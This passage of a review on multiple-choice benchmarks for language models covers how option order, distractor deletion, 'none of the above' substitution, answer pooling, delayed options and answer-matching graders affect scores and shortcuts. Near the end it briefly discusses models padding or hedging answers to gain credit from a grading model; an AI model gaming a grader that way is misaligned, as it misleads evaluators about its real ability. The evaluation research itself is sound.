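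A model's score can therefore stay nearly the same after shuffling even if its answers depend heavily on order. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, tested two models on six medical benchmarks, with the original distractors and two sets of new ones. Shuffling changed the average score by less than one point for every pairing of model and distractor set. DeepSeek V3's average, for example, went from 66.70% to 67.02% with the original distractors. Scores on individual benchmarks changed by up to about three points, some rising and some falling.

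Models that get nearly everything right have few answers left to change. Five of the eight reasoning models that Ku tested scored between 97% and 99% on 1,037 law school admission questions, and shuffling had no meaningful effect. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that shows no order effects on an easy benchmark may therefore still show them on a harder one.

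Some recent models are still exceptions. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks, once with the answer options in their original order and twice in a random order. Smaller models' scores tended to vary more. Among the strongest models, xAI's Grok 4 stood out, with a gap of 11 percentage points between its best and worst scores on M-ARC, a small benchmark.

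Scores can also vary because a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. To separate this from the effect of shuffling, Warner and colleagues ran three models again with the order fixed. Grok 4's range fell from 11 points to 2, so order explained most of it. GPT-5.1's range fell only from 5 points to 3, so much of its variation would have occurred without shuffling. Any study that attributes small changes to shuffling needs this control.

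Shuffling can raise or lower scores. In *Senses Wide Shut*, it changed the scores of five of eight open models on misleading questions by 2 points or less. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni lost 11.2 points, while Video-SALMONN-2 gained 5.4 on questions with misleading audio, because the original order had worked against it. Order can also affect comparisons between models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined visual tasks on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. Reversing the options of a jigsaw task cut the gap from 30 to 9, mainly because the larger model improved. None of the six gaps checked in the paper changed direction.

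### Uniform labels and memorised positions

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tried to remove the influence of option letters altogether. They put an identical dash before every option and asked the tested model to write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model then found the option closest in meaning to that answer. This method adds about 3% to the computation and does not need access to the tested model's probabilities.

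They tested 13 open models on five benchmarks, moving the correct answer to each position in turn. The protocol cut the variance of a model's accuracy across these versions to about a third of what it was with the usual letters, and average accuracy fell only slightly. Variance fell by about 89% on CommonsenseQA but hardly at all on MMLU-Pro.

Some of the variance came from the experiment's design. The prompts included solved examples, and on most benchmarks the researchers moved the correct answers in the examples to the same position as those in the test questions. A model could therefore learn from the examples that the correct answer was always in one position, such as C.

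To show how strong this cue was, Nowak and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and marked a random option in each as correct. Some models scored above 95% when the options were labelled with letters. With the new protocol, several fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but others still scored around 50%. Shuffling each test question independently of the examples would have made the pattern useless, as it would any other position rule. On GPQA, where the examples stayed unchanged, the protocol still cut the variance by about half.

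Marking the options with dashes instead of letters does not remove the need to shuffle them, because one option still comes first and another last. It also leaves cues in the text, such as an option's length.

Models may also have memorised answer positions in MMLU-Pro. Many did better in its original order than in any version with the answers moved, with both letters and dashes as option labels. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to a strong reliance on position. A fixed preference for certain positions cannot easily explain it, because accuracy in the original order should then be roughly the average of the accuracies at each position, which cannot exceed the highest of them. A model that had seen the questions in their original order could do better in that order than in any other. The evidence is not conclusive, because moving the answers in the solved examples may also have disrupted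 the models. Shuffling only the test questions would separate the two explanations.

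## Deleting or exchanging options within a question

Shuffling keeps the same options in each question, so cues in their wording remain. Deleting or exchanging options changes which options a model can compare, which may weaken or strengthen these cues.

Suppose the correct answer in a four-option benchmark is the longest option in 40% of questions, the second longest in 25%, the third longest in 20% and the shortest in 15%. A model that always picks the longest option scores 40%, which is a normalised shortcut score of 0.20.

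Now delete one distractor at random from each question. If the correct answer was the longest option, it still is. If it was the second longest, only one of the three distractors was longer, and the deletion removes that one a third of the time. The rule now scores

40% + 25%/3 ≈ 48.3%,

and its normalised score is (3 × 0.483 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.225, slightly worse than before. Other choices of distractor give very different results.

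| Distractor deleted | Score of "pick the longest" | Chance level | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| One at random | 48.3% | 33.3% | 0.225 |
| The shortest | 40.0% | 33.3% | 0.10 |
| The longest | 65.0% | 33.3% | 0.475 |

Deleting the shortest distractor halves the normalised score of the rule that picks the longest option, but only because the chance level rises. The rule still gets 40% of the questions right. Deleting distractors can't lower that figure, because a correct answer that is the longest option stays the longest when others are removed. The same is true of any cue that scores each option separately, such as the number of negations. Deletion more easily breaks cues that depend on comparing several options, such as which one is the odd one out.

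A designer who knows the cue can balance it exactly by cutting each question to two options. In the example, the correct answer is longer than some distractors and shorter than others in 45% of questions, so the designer can keep either a longer or a shorter distractor in these. Keeping a shorter one in 10% of all questions and a longer one in the other 35% makes the correct answer the longer option in exactly half of all questions. This balances only length, so other cues can remain, as they did in the two-option version of TruthfulQA.

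Every deletion also makes the benchmark less precise. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with four options, 73.3% with three and 80% with two. Its lead over a model that knows 50% shrinks from 7.5 points to 6.7 and then 5, so the designer needs more questions to tell the two apart. Random deletion is the easiest kind to automate, but it removes options without regard to the cue or the quality of the distractors. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses random deletion to vary the number of options in training data.

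### Deleting distractors that nobody picks

Medical educators often recommend fewer options because many distractors attract almost no one. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* examined 1,920 distractors from five-option exams. Of these, 55.3% were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, and 17.8% were chosen by none. The paper estimated that the average mark would rise by only 1% with four options and 3% with three.

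Trials and simulations have found little or no loss of reliability, a measure of how consistently an exam ranks people, when questions have one fewer wrong option. In *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, three-option questions were about 2% easier than four-option questions on one medical training exam and not significantly different in difficulty on another. Reliability went from 0.75 to 0.74 on the first exam and from 0.62 to 0.67 on the second. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* simulated removing one wrong option from questions in a Chinese national exam and found no loss of reliability and no increase in estimated guessing. But the options that remain are not necessarily good. In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, 44% of the wrong options in a three-option test still did not work as distractors,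 compared with 56% in a five-option test.

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, made a similar cut for language models. In their benchmark, models choose the moral that fits each of 709 fables and short stories. The hardest version had more than five options per question, typically eight, because the researchers had added distractors to mislead the models. They then cut the list to five by removing distractors that the model had not chosen. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 63.9%, and GPT-4o's from 71.7% to 73.1%. If the models had guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, going from eight options to five would have raised these scores to about 66.3% and 74.1%. The smaller rises make sense, because the models had already been rejecting the deleted options.

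The models could read the fables, so this experiment doesn't show what the deletion did to shortcuts. In principle, removing absurd options can keep a shortcut from looking like knowledge. A model that can rule out two absurd options of four without the stem, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50%, well above the chance level of 25%. After the designer deletes the absurd options, the model still scores 50%, but that is now the chance level.

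Whether a distractor is useless depends on the model being tested. One distractor in the main version of MORABLES is the moral of another fable with similar characters. GPT-4o chose it 1.6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 12.9% of the time. A designer who relied on GPT-4o's answers might delete an option that helps separate weaker models.

Deleting distractors could lose a substantial amount of information about a model. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) measured how much a model's answers reveal about its ability, using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. Recording which option a model chose gave on average 101% more information per question than recording only whether it was right. Deleting a distractor loses some of this information if it attracts mainly weaker models, but none if no model picks it. However, information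 about a model's ability doesn't necessarily show what the model misunderstood. Raman and colleagues found that a model's choice of wrong option often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake.

*Proof2Hybrid* (2025), which presents a method for generating mathematics questions, uses several models to decide which distractors to drop. Each model judges several times whether a distractor is mathematically correct. With five models and four judgements each, for example, the method could keep distractors that the models mark as wrong between 11 and 18 times out of 20. It would drop those marked wrong more often because they are too easy to spot, and those marked wrong less often because the models may be unable to judge them, or they may even be true. The filter judges each distractor individually, so it can miss cues that appear only when a model compares the options.

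Marcuzzo and colleagues found such a cue while choosing distractors for MORABLES. They considered including the opposite of each correct moral but left the opposites out, partly because a model could notice the contrasting pair and ignore the other options. The opposites were also easy to reject. When GPT-4o had to choose between a moral and its opposite, it was right 97.6% of the time when shown the fable and 89.8% of the time without it.

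### Adding options

Some researchers have instead added options to make elimination harder. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 385 law questions in versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Each question had five legal statements, and each option named a combination of them, such as "i and iii". The stem and statements stayed the same, and the researchers drew the wrong options at random from the incorrect combinations. Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the 32-option version listed every possible combination.

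Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest with four options, fell from 68.6% to 35.6%. Its normalised score also fell, so the lower chance level cannot explain the whole drop. The last column of the table gives the predictions of a simple model of partial knowledge.

| Options | Chance level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Normalised score | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 68.6% | 0.58 | 71% |
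| 8 | 12.5% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 56% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 45.2% | 0.42 | 44% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 35.6% | 0.34 | 36% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the models' sensitivity to the number of options to spurious signals and guessing. The prediction does not rely on spurious signals. It assumes that a model judges each statement correctly 81.35% of the time, makes its errors independently, and picks the option closest to its judgements, breaking ties at random. When all 32 combinations are listed, the model answers correctly only if it judges all five statements correctly, which happens 0.8135⁵ ≈ 35.6% of the time. When only four are listed, a model that misjudges one statement can still answer correctly, because its combination is often not listed and the closest option is then usually the correct one.

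Partial knowledge of the law, combined with help from a short list of options, could therefore explain most of the drop. Ovcharov's choices-only test supports this explanation, since models did no better than chance on LEXam. A long list removes help that a model gets while solving the question, which is a different problem from a cue that lets it answer without using the question.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) uses 100 options to try to neutralise shortcuts based on elimination. More options make guessing less likely to succeed, but they can also introduce new cues if the added distractors share a style, as those in MMLU-Pro probably do.

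### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above"

A designer can also replace the correct answer with "none of the above". A model then can't pick out the correct answer by its memorised wording or its style, and has to reject every other option instead.

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made this replacement in every question, using the words "None of the other answers". They tested models on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private collection at university entrance level. On the English version of MMLU, GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

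The researchers see these drops as evidence that models rely on memory. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, which fits the idea that they had seen some of MMLU before. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. The researchers also mention that models may have learned to avoid "None of the above" because it is seldom correct in ordinary tests, which could explain the scores below chance.

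MORABLES provides evidence of this aversion. When Marcuzzo and colleagues made the same replacement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 17.3%, below the 20% expected by chance. They had also asked each model separately whether each moral was true or false for its fable. In about 38% of the cases where Claude wrongly chose a moral over "none", it had already labeled that moral false. Memory of the correct answer cannot easily explain why a model would choose an option it had rejected.

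Replacing the correct answer with "none" in every question also creates a shortcut, because a model that always answers "none" scores 100%. The method may be useful as a one-off diagnosis, but a model trained on a few such questions would quickly learn the rule.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random and adds "None of the above" as the last option. The new option is correct when the removed one was the right answer. In four-option questions this happens a quarter of the time, so always choosing "None of the above" does no better than guessing. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 points across 18 open models. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar scores on the original questions (74.7% and 76.8%), but Qwen fell to 54.9% and Llama to 67.0%.

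Replacing an option with "none of the above" doesn't work for questions that ask for the best answer, because their distractors are partly right. If the best answer is removed, the second best becomes correct, and "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these questions, which made up about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged. The classifier caught more than 98.9% of them.

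How much does random replacement weaken a cue in the text? In the example at the start of this section, the correct answer is still present in three quarters of the questions, and it is then the longest of the three remaining original options 48.3% of the time. A model that picks the longest of these options and ignores "none" therefore scores

0.75 × 48.3% ≈ 36.3%.

Its normalised score falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so it keeps three quarters of its advantage. The large drops in accuracy on WiCkeD show that the questions became harder, but they are weak evidence about whether the old cues are gone.

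Raman and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models only the options. They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", worded this way because they had shuffled the order. It replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a random distractor in the rest. With this change, reasoning models' lead over non-reasoning models fell from 12.63 points to 5.29. Scores on most benchmarks moved closer to chance, although ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA remained highly exploitable.

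The reasoning models chose "none" 55.8% of the time and the non-reasoning models 30.1%, though it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models more often treated the item as a trick question and "none" as a common answer to such questions. The fix had introduced a new cue, which misled the models here because the designers had kept "none" from being correct too often.

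This makes the smaller lead hard to interpret. If a model's choice of "none" is unrelated to whether "none" is correct, those choices are right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The model can then benefit from other cues only in the remaining 44.2% of questions. This alone would shrink a lead of 12.63 points to about 5.6 points, assuming that non-reasoning models had little advantage to lose. The options may therefore have contained nearly as much information about the answer as before, with models using less of it because they often chose "none".

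When the models could also see the question, the preference for "none" mostly disappeared. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none" in 58% of the questions where it was correct, and 85% of its "none" answers were right. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model was choosing "none" selectively. Its misses in the other 42% could reflect an aversion to "none", ordinary errors or both.

Listing "none" among the options, instead of only mentioning it in the instructions, has a large effect. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) deleted the correct answers from some reading questions. Qwen3 8B chose a wrong answer to 97.5% of these questions when the instructions said it could write "none", and to 45.7% when "none of these answers is correct" was one of the options. But with the option listed, it also wrongly chose "none" on 18.9% of the questions that did have a correct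 answer.

*VGenST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about generated videos, uses two versions of each question, one where "None of these" is an extra wrong option and one where it replaces the correct answer. A model that always chose "none" would average 50% across the two versions, but would score zero if it got credit only for answering both correctly. A model that never chose "none" would also score zero under that rule.

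### Pooling the options of several questions

Designers can also keep the correct answer and exchange the distractors. Taking distractors from unrelated questions removes many cues but often makes a question too easy, as it did in the medical tests by Gu and colleagues. Eltahir and colleagues tried to avoid this by mixing the options of questions on the same passage or topic, a method they call answer pooling. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark with long passages and four options per question, it works as follows:

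1. Remove questions that at least two of three models can answer without the passage.
2. Group five of the remaining questions on the same passage.
3. Put all 20 of their options into one shuffled list, merging any duplicates.
4. Ask the model to match each question with one option, using each option at most once.
5. Score each question separately, and count how many groups the model gets entirely right.

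The method needs no new questions or options. To guess a whole group correctly, a model must pick the right option out of 20 for the first question, then out of 19 for the second, and so on. The probability is

1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1/1,860,480,

or about 5 in 10 million. For M options and N questions, the general formula is (M − N)!/M!. Guessing five separate four-option questions succeeds with probability (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000.

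Pooling lowered the accuracy of all 11 models tested on QuALITY, by between 3 and 24 percentage points. The table shows five of them. Its last column shows a control in which the researchers kept the questions, the correct answers and the number of options, but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group.

| Model | Separate questions | Pooled | Unrelated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
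| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 76.1% |

Every model did at least as well with the unrelated pool as with separate questions, so reading a long list and matching five questions at once can't explain the lower scores. The models lost accuracy only when the list contained plausible wrong answers.

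Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit". They argue that a model that can identify the correct answer will choose it from either list, while one that merely rated the other three options less plausible may choose an answer to another question. Some of the loss occurs because guesses succeed less often when there are more options. If Qwen2.5 7B always answered some questions correctly and chose at random on the rest, moving from 4 options to 20 would lower its score from 70.4% to about 62.5%. That accounts for about 8 of the 24 points it lost, so the extra options must also have misled it.

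Pooling the options from several questions can weaken a cue that the correct answers share. Suppose all the correct answers are unusually long, and a model can pick them out without reading the questions. It would score 100% if each question had its own options. If five questions shared a pool of 20 options, the model could still find the five correct answers, but it would have to match them to the questions. Matching at random would get one of the five right on average, with a 1 in 120 chance of getting all five right.

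However, a model that can see the questions may be able to tell which options originally belonged to each one. On QuALITY, models chose one of the question's own four options 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Most of the models were right much less often, so many of their wrong answers must have been the question's original distractors. A cue such as length could still help a model choose among the original options.

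Pooling also did not make the models depend more on the passage. Without the passage, they lost an average of 56% of their accuracy on separate QuALITY questions and 49% on pooled ones. On RACE, another reading benchmark, the figures were 43% and 37%. These results give no sign that pooling removed the shortcuts that let models answer without the passage, though the models still saw the questions, so the tests do not measure how much the options alone reveal.

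The number of distractors also affects how hard the pooled task is. MMMU-Pro has nine wrong options per question. When the researchers put only three of them into the pool, the task was easier than the original ten-option questions, and it became harder as they added the rest. Pooling related questions also makes the task harder. On RACE, five models averaged 89.1% on separate questions, 77.5% on pools that mixed questions from different passages, and 71.6% on pools from a single passage.

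The main risk of combining related questions is that an option may correctly answer more than one of them. For example, "He was afraid of losing his job" could explain two different decisions by the same character. A model could then lose a point for choosing a correct answer. To check for this, Eltahir and colleagues showed three models the passage, a question, its correct answer and the whole pool of options, and asked whether any other option was also fully correct. At least two models agreed on such an option for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). In 36 cases it was the correct answer to another question, and in 77 it was a wrong option, possibly one of the question's own.

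These 113 questions affected 83 of the 300 groups, since one ambiguous question spoils a group. Removing those groups raised the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash got entirely right from 52.0% to 56.2%. The three checking models were also among the models tested, and they could have missed ambiguities or reported false ones, so a designer would still need people to review the pools.

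## Withholding the options until the model has reasoned

The most extreme form of option deletion is to remove every option, so that the model reasons from the stem alone. The researcher can then show the options and ask for a letter, which keeps the grading simple, but a cue in the options can still affect the final choice. Grading the model's free answer instead avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable grader and questions that make sense without options.

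### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman and colleagues compared these arrangements on the same 27 models and 15 benchmarks as in their choices-only test. In the ordinary format, the model received the question and options and then reasoned. In the free format, it received only the question, and a program compared its answer with the correct one. In a two-stage format, it reasoned about the question before receiving the options.

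Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the ordinary multiple-choice format than without options, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options and could gain at most 23 points.

Guessing accounts for part of any such gap, because a model can guess from a list but rarely from nothing. To remove this part, Raman and colleagues calculate the excess

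E = (A<sub>MC</sub> − 1/k) − A<sub>FT</sub>(k − 1)/k,

where A<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with the options, A<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy on free-text answers and k is the number of options. For a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them,

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random among four options would score 60% + 40%/4 = 70%, so the other 20 points must come from something else.

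The excess is a poor way to rank strong models, because it cannot be larger than (1 − A<sub>FT</sub>)(k − 1)/k. For o3, with four options, this limit is 0.17. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so those that did worst without them had the largest excess. This partly explains why the three models with the largest excess had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

A model might also gain from the options by calculating a slightly wrong answer and choosing the nearest one on the list. Chandak and colleagues recorded Google's Gemma 3 27B choosing the nearest option on the entropy question from MMLU-Pro. It calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose 3.2 J/K. The correct answer was 0, but the same tactic would correct a small arithmetic error.

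Raman and colleagues found that when reasoning models got a question right with the options and wrong without them, they had chosen the option nearest to their free answer in only about 23% of cases. The figure varied widely among the other models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B. The remaining cases are not all shortcuts, since a model can also try again when its result is not listed, or use the list to work out what kind of answer the question requires. The reasoning models also ran with some randomness, so they would have gotten some questions right in one run and wrong in another regardless of the options.

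The grading may also have widened the gap. Raman and colleagues compared free answers only on questions whose correct answers their program could process, mainly numbers and formulas. Any correct answer the program failed to recognise would have lowered the free-text score.

The two-stage format tests more directly whether the timing matters. Models without built-in reasoning, and Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off for the second stage, had to give a single letter as soon as they saw the options. Some models then picked a wrong letter after giving a correct free answer, so the researchers counted a question as correct if either answer was right. They also subtracted what each model could gain from the options alone:

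E<sub>QMC</sub> = (A<sub>QMC</sub> − A<sub>MC-only</sub>) − (A<sub>S</sub> − 1/k).

Here A<sub>QMC</sub> is accuracy in the ordinary format, A<sub>MC-only</sub> is choices-only accuracy and A<sub>S</sub> is the combined accuracy from the two-stage test. If these are 85%, 35% and 70% with four options, the result is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The result was positive for all but one of the models tested this way. The subtraction probably removes too much, because a model can often solve questions that it could also answer from the options alone. A positive result is therefore fairly good evidence that models gain from reasoning with the question and options together.

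Delaying the options does not ensure that a reasoning model finishes reasoning before it sees them. Most reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, so the second stage gives them another chance to use the options. They did better in the two-stage format than in the ordinary one, again counting either answer. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a good guide to performance without options only if all the reasoning comes before the options appear.

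### When the options lower the score

Showing a model the answer options can lower its accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. One of its benchmarks, HiToM, asks where characters in a story think an object is, and the answer is always a place named in the story. Removing the options raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% and raised Qwen3 8B's from 48.1% to 62.9% when it used reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

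One HiToM question printed in the paper has 15 options. If every HiToM question had that many, R1's excess would be about −0.16, meaning the options would have hurt R1 more than they helped. Gong and colleagues found that models shown the options tended to look for a justification for each one instead of following the story step by step. Another possible cause is the 2,048-token limit on most models' replies. R1's errors clustered in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length at which a reply would reach that limit, so some models may have run out of tokens while checking 15 options.

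The researchers then had models reason without seeing the options and choose from them afterwards. This raised accuracy on HiToM, but the method also cut off overlong reasoning, and doing that alone had also helped. The method did not help on two other benchmarks, where the questions had many reasonable answers. For example, when asked why one girl smiled at another, a model suggested that they were agreeing to go to the park, which was not one of the four options. Withholding the options works best when the question alone determines the answer.

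### Showing a video agent the options at its last step

An agent, a model that works in several steps and uses tools, can also use the options to decide what to look for. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested this with three agents that search videos for evidence. Their method, Option-Delayed Replay, works as follows:

1. The agent investigates the question without seeing the options, while a program records every step.
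2. The program restores the record up to a chosen point, either halfway or at the end, and adds the options.
3. The agent continues from there. If the options appear at the end, all it can do is choose one.

The table shows results for one agent, a proprietary system called Gaia. For the "matched" column, another model, which did not see the video, picked the option closest in meaning to Gaia's free answer. The "graded" column gives the share of free answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated at least 80 out of 100 against the correct option. For the "no video" column, Gaia had only the question and options.

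| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options at last step | Free answer, matched | Free answer, graded | No video | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 55.5% | 42.2% | 20.0% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 80.8% | 72.8% | 18.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 58.7% | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 65.6% | 60.8% | 51.6% | 42.7% | 37.3% |
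| Perception Test | 80.6% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 12.8% |

Across all three agents and six benchmarks, accuracy when the agents were given the options only at the last step was within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice. The difference may be somewhat larger on LVBench, where human annotators later corrected the answer key for about a fifth of the questions. Under the corrected key, Gaia scored 86.3% with the options given from the start and 80.9% with them given at the last step, a gap of 5.4 points, up from about 3.

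One reading is that the agents searched well without the options and needed them only to express what they had found. Revealing the options halfway had little effect on where the agent looked. It searched for clips more often, in 10.1% of its next actions instead of 4.0%, but it did not stop earlier or move to different parts of the video.

The other reading is that the final choice still exploits cues in the options. Without the video, Gaia kept about half of its ordinary accuracy, or 26% of its advantage over chance. Some cues are easy to see, as in an EgoSchema question that asks for two materials a person used to stir paint, where only one option names two. An agent that sees the options at the last step can use this cue regardless of how well it searched.

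The matched scores fit either reading. They come from the same searches as the last-step scores but are lower on all six benchmarks. The matching model sometimes found no suitable option, which counted as an error, but this cannot explain the whole difference on any benchmark except Perception Test. On LVBench, for example, it happened for 10.0% of the answers. Counting all of these as correct would raise the matched score to 77.8%, still below the last-step score of 79.2%. The agent must therefore have used something at the last step that was missing from its free answer. This could have been evidence from the video that it had seen but not written down, or a cue in the options.

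The no-video scores limit how much shortcuts can explain. On NExT-QA, Gaia scored 85.5% when it saw the options only at the last step and 42.2% without the video, so it got at least 43% of the questions right only when it had the video. Up to half of its correct answers could still have come from the question and options alone. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that showing the options at the last step preserves whatever advantage they give without the video. Their experiment is good evidence that the agents did not need the options for their searches, but it does not show that they chose their final answers without shortcuts.

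The large drop in scores on graded free answers is weaker evidence than it seems. On EgoSchema, only 18.2% of Gaia's free answers reached a rating of 80, yet 72.8% were closest in meaning to the correct option. The grader used that option's text as its reference, so an agent could lose credit for describing the same event differently. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the cut-off. Averaged over all agents, benchmarks and graders, along with one model that answered directly, multiple-choice scores were higher than free-answer scores by 13.0 points with a cut-off of 50, 29.1 with 80 and 42.2 with 90. The two grading models' scores for the same answers also differed by up to 11.9 points.

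### Grading free answers by matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a simpler grading task, which they call answer matching. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the correct option, and checks whether the two match. The answer must contain at least as much information as the correct option, so "Labrador" is accepted when the correct option is "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1%.

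The grader does not have to solve the question, which makes its job much easier. On the hardest MATH problems, DeepSeek V3 agreed with a rule-based checker with a Scott's π of 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference, and 0.98 when it had one. The measure is

π = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − P<sub>e</sub>),

where P<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which two graders agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If the graders accept shares p and q of the answers, and m is the average of p and q, then P<sub>e</sub> = m² + (1 − m)².

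Simple agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time. But for this grader m is 0.85, P<sub>e</sub> is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, which is slightly worse than chance.

Similar average scores can also hide disagreement about individual questions. In another format, the tested model received each option separately and had to accept the correct one and reject all the others. Its accuracy on MATH was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43.

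No program can check most answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers hand-graded about 800 answers from each benchmark, produced by four models. On both benchmarks, recent models that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even the small Qwen3 4B came close. Agreement was lower when models judged without a reference, and over 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

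These results come from favourable conditions, since they cover only questions that had a single correct answer and that both people considered specific enough to answer without options. The people also graded each answer by comparing it with the reference, so their agreement with the matching model does not show that the reference was right.

Matching adds little to the cost of testing. With DeepSeek V3 as the matching model, the whole procedure cost no more than multiple choice over 17 models, and with Llama 4 Scout it cost less. Most of the cost comes from the tested models' replies, which were longer when the models saw options, partly because of such repeated attempts.

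The method is much less reliable when a question has several correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that graders working from references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several graders does not help, because they all make the same error. A list of acceptable answers would reduce the problem, but some questions have too many to list. For example, a question might ask for any network in which the shortest route between two points has a given length. A program can check that length far more easily than a grader can compare the network with every valid one.

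A model might also gain credit by padding its answer or hedging between several possibilities. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that such simple tactics generally did not raise scores, although one small matching model was far too lenient, even with ordinary answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones, since a model that does well only on the matched test may be exploiting the grader.

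### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions cannot be properly answered without their options. The criteria in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* rule out stems that contain "which of the following" or "EXCEPT", that ask which option "best describes" something, or that refer to figures among the options. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 medical questions and also removed those that asked for a false statement or had options that referred to one another.

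Screening questions by phrase is quick but imprecise. Without options, "Which of the following is true of mercury?" has countless correct answers, but "Which of the following metals is liquid at room temperature?" needs only a small edit. A filter for "which of the following" removes both. Raman and colleagues used such a filter and also dropped stems that did not end in a full stop or question mark. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130, and they acknowledge that it probably removed some usable ones.

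Chandak and colleagues judged the content of each question instead. DeepSeek V3 first rated how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone without its options, and about 5,500 of the 12,000 passed. From these, the researchers drew 800 questions balanced across subjects, and the two human graders accepted 493. If that sample is representative, a little over a quarter of the benchmark is suitable for use without options. On GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions remained.

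The human review removed many of the questions on law, psychology and history, so the remaining questions lean toward science and mathematics, where a single numerical answer is common. A model strong in mathematics and weak in law could therefore rise in the rankings even if its answers to the remaining questions did not change. To separate this effect from that of the format, a researcher should compare multiple-choice and free-answer scores on the same remaining questions, and also report multiple-choice scores on the removed ones.

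Rewriting questions takes much more work than using a phrase filter, but it can preserve more of the benchmark because it avoids leaving out whole types of question that relied on a list of options. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, used a language model to turn 1,050 multiple-choice items into open questions. Where an item had several correct statements, the new question included the number of points the answer should contain. Three experts then checked that each rewritten question tested the same level of knowledge and reasoning as the original.

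## Deleting questions that the options answer

Rewriting questions takes time, so many designers instead delete the ones that a model can answer without reading them properly. Most versions of this repair follow the same loop:

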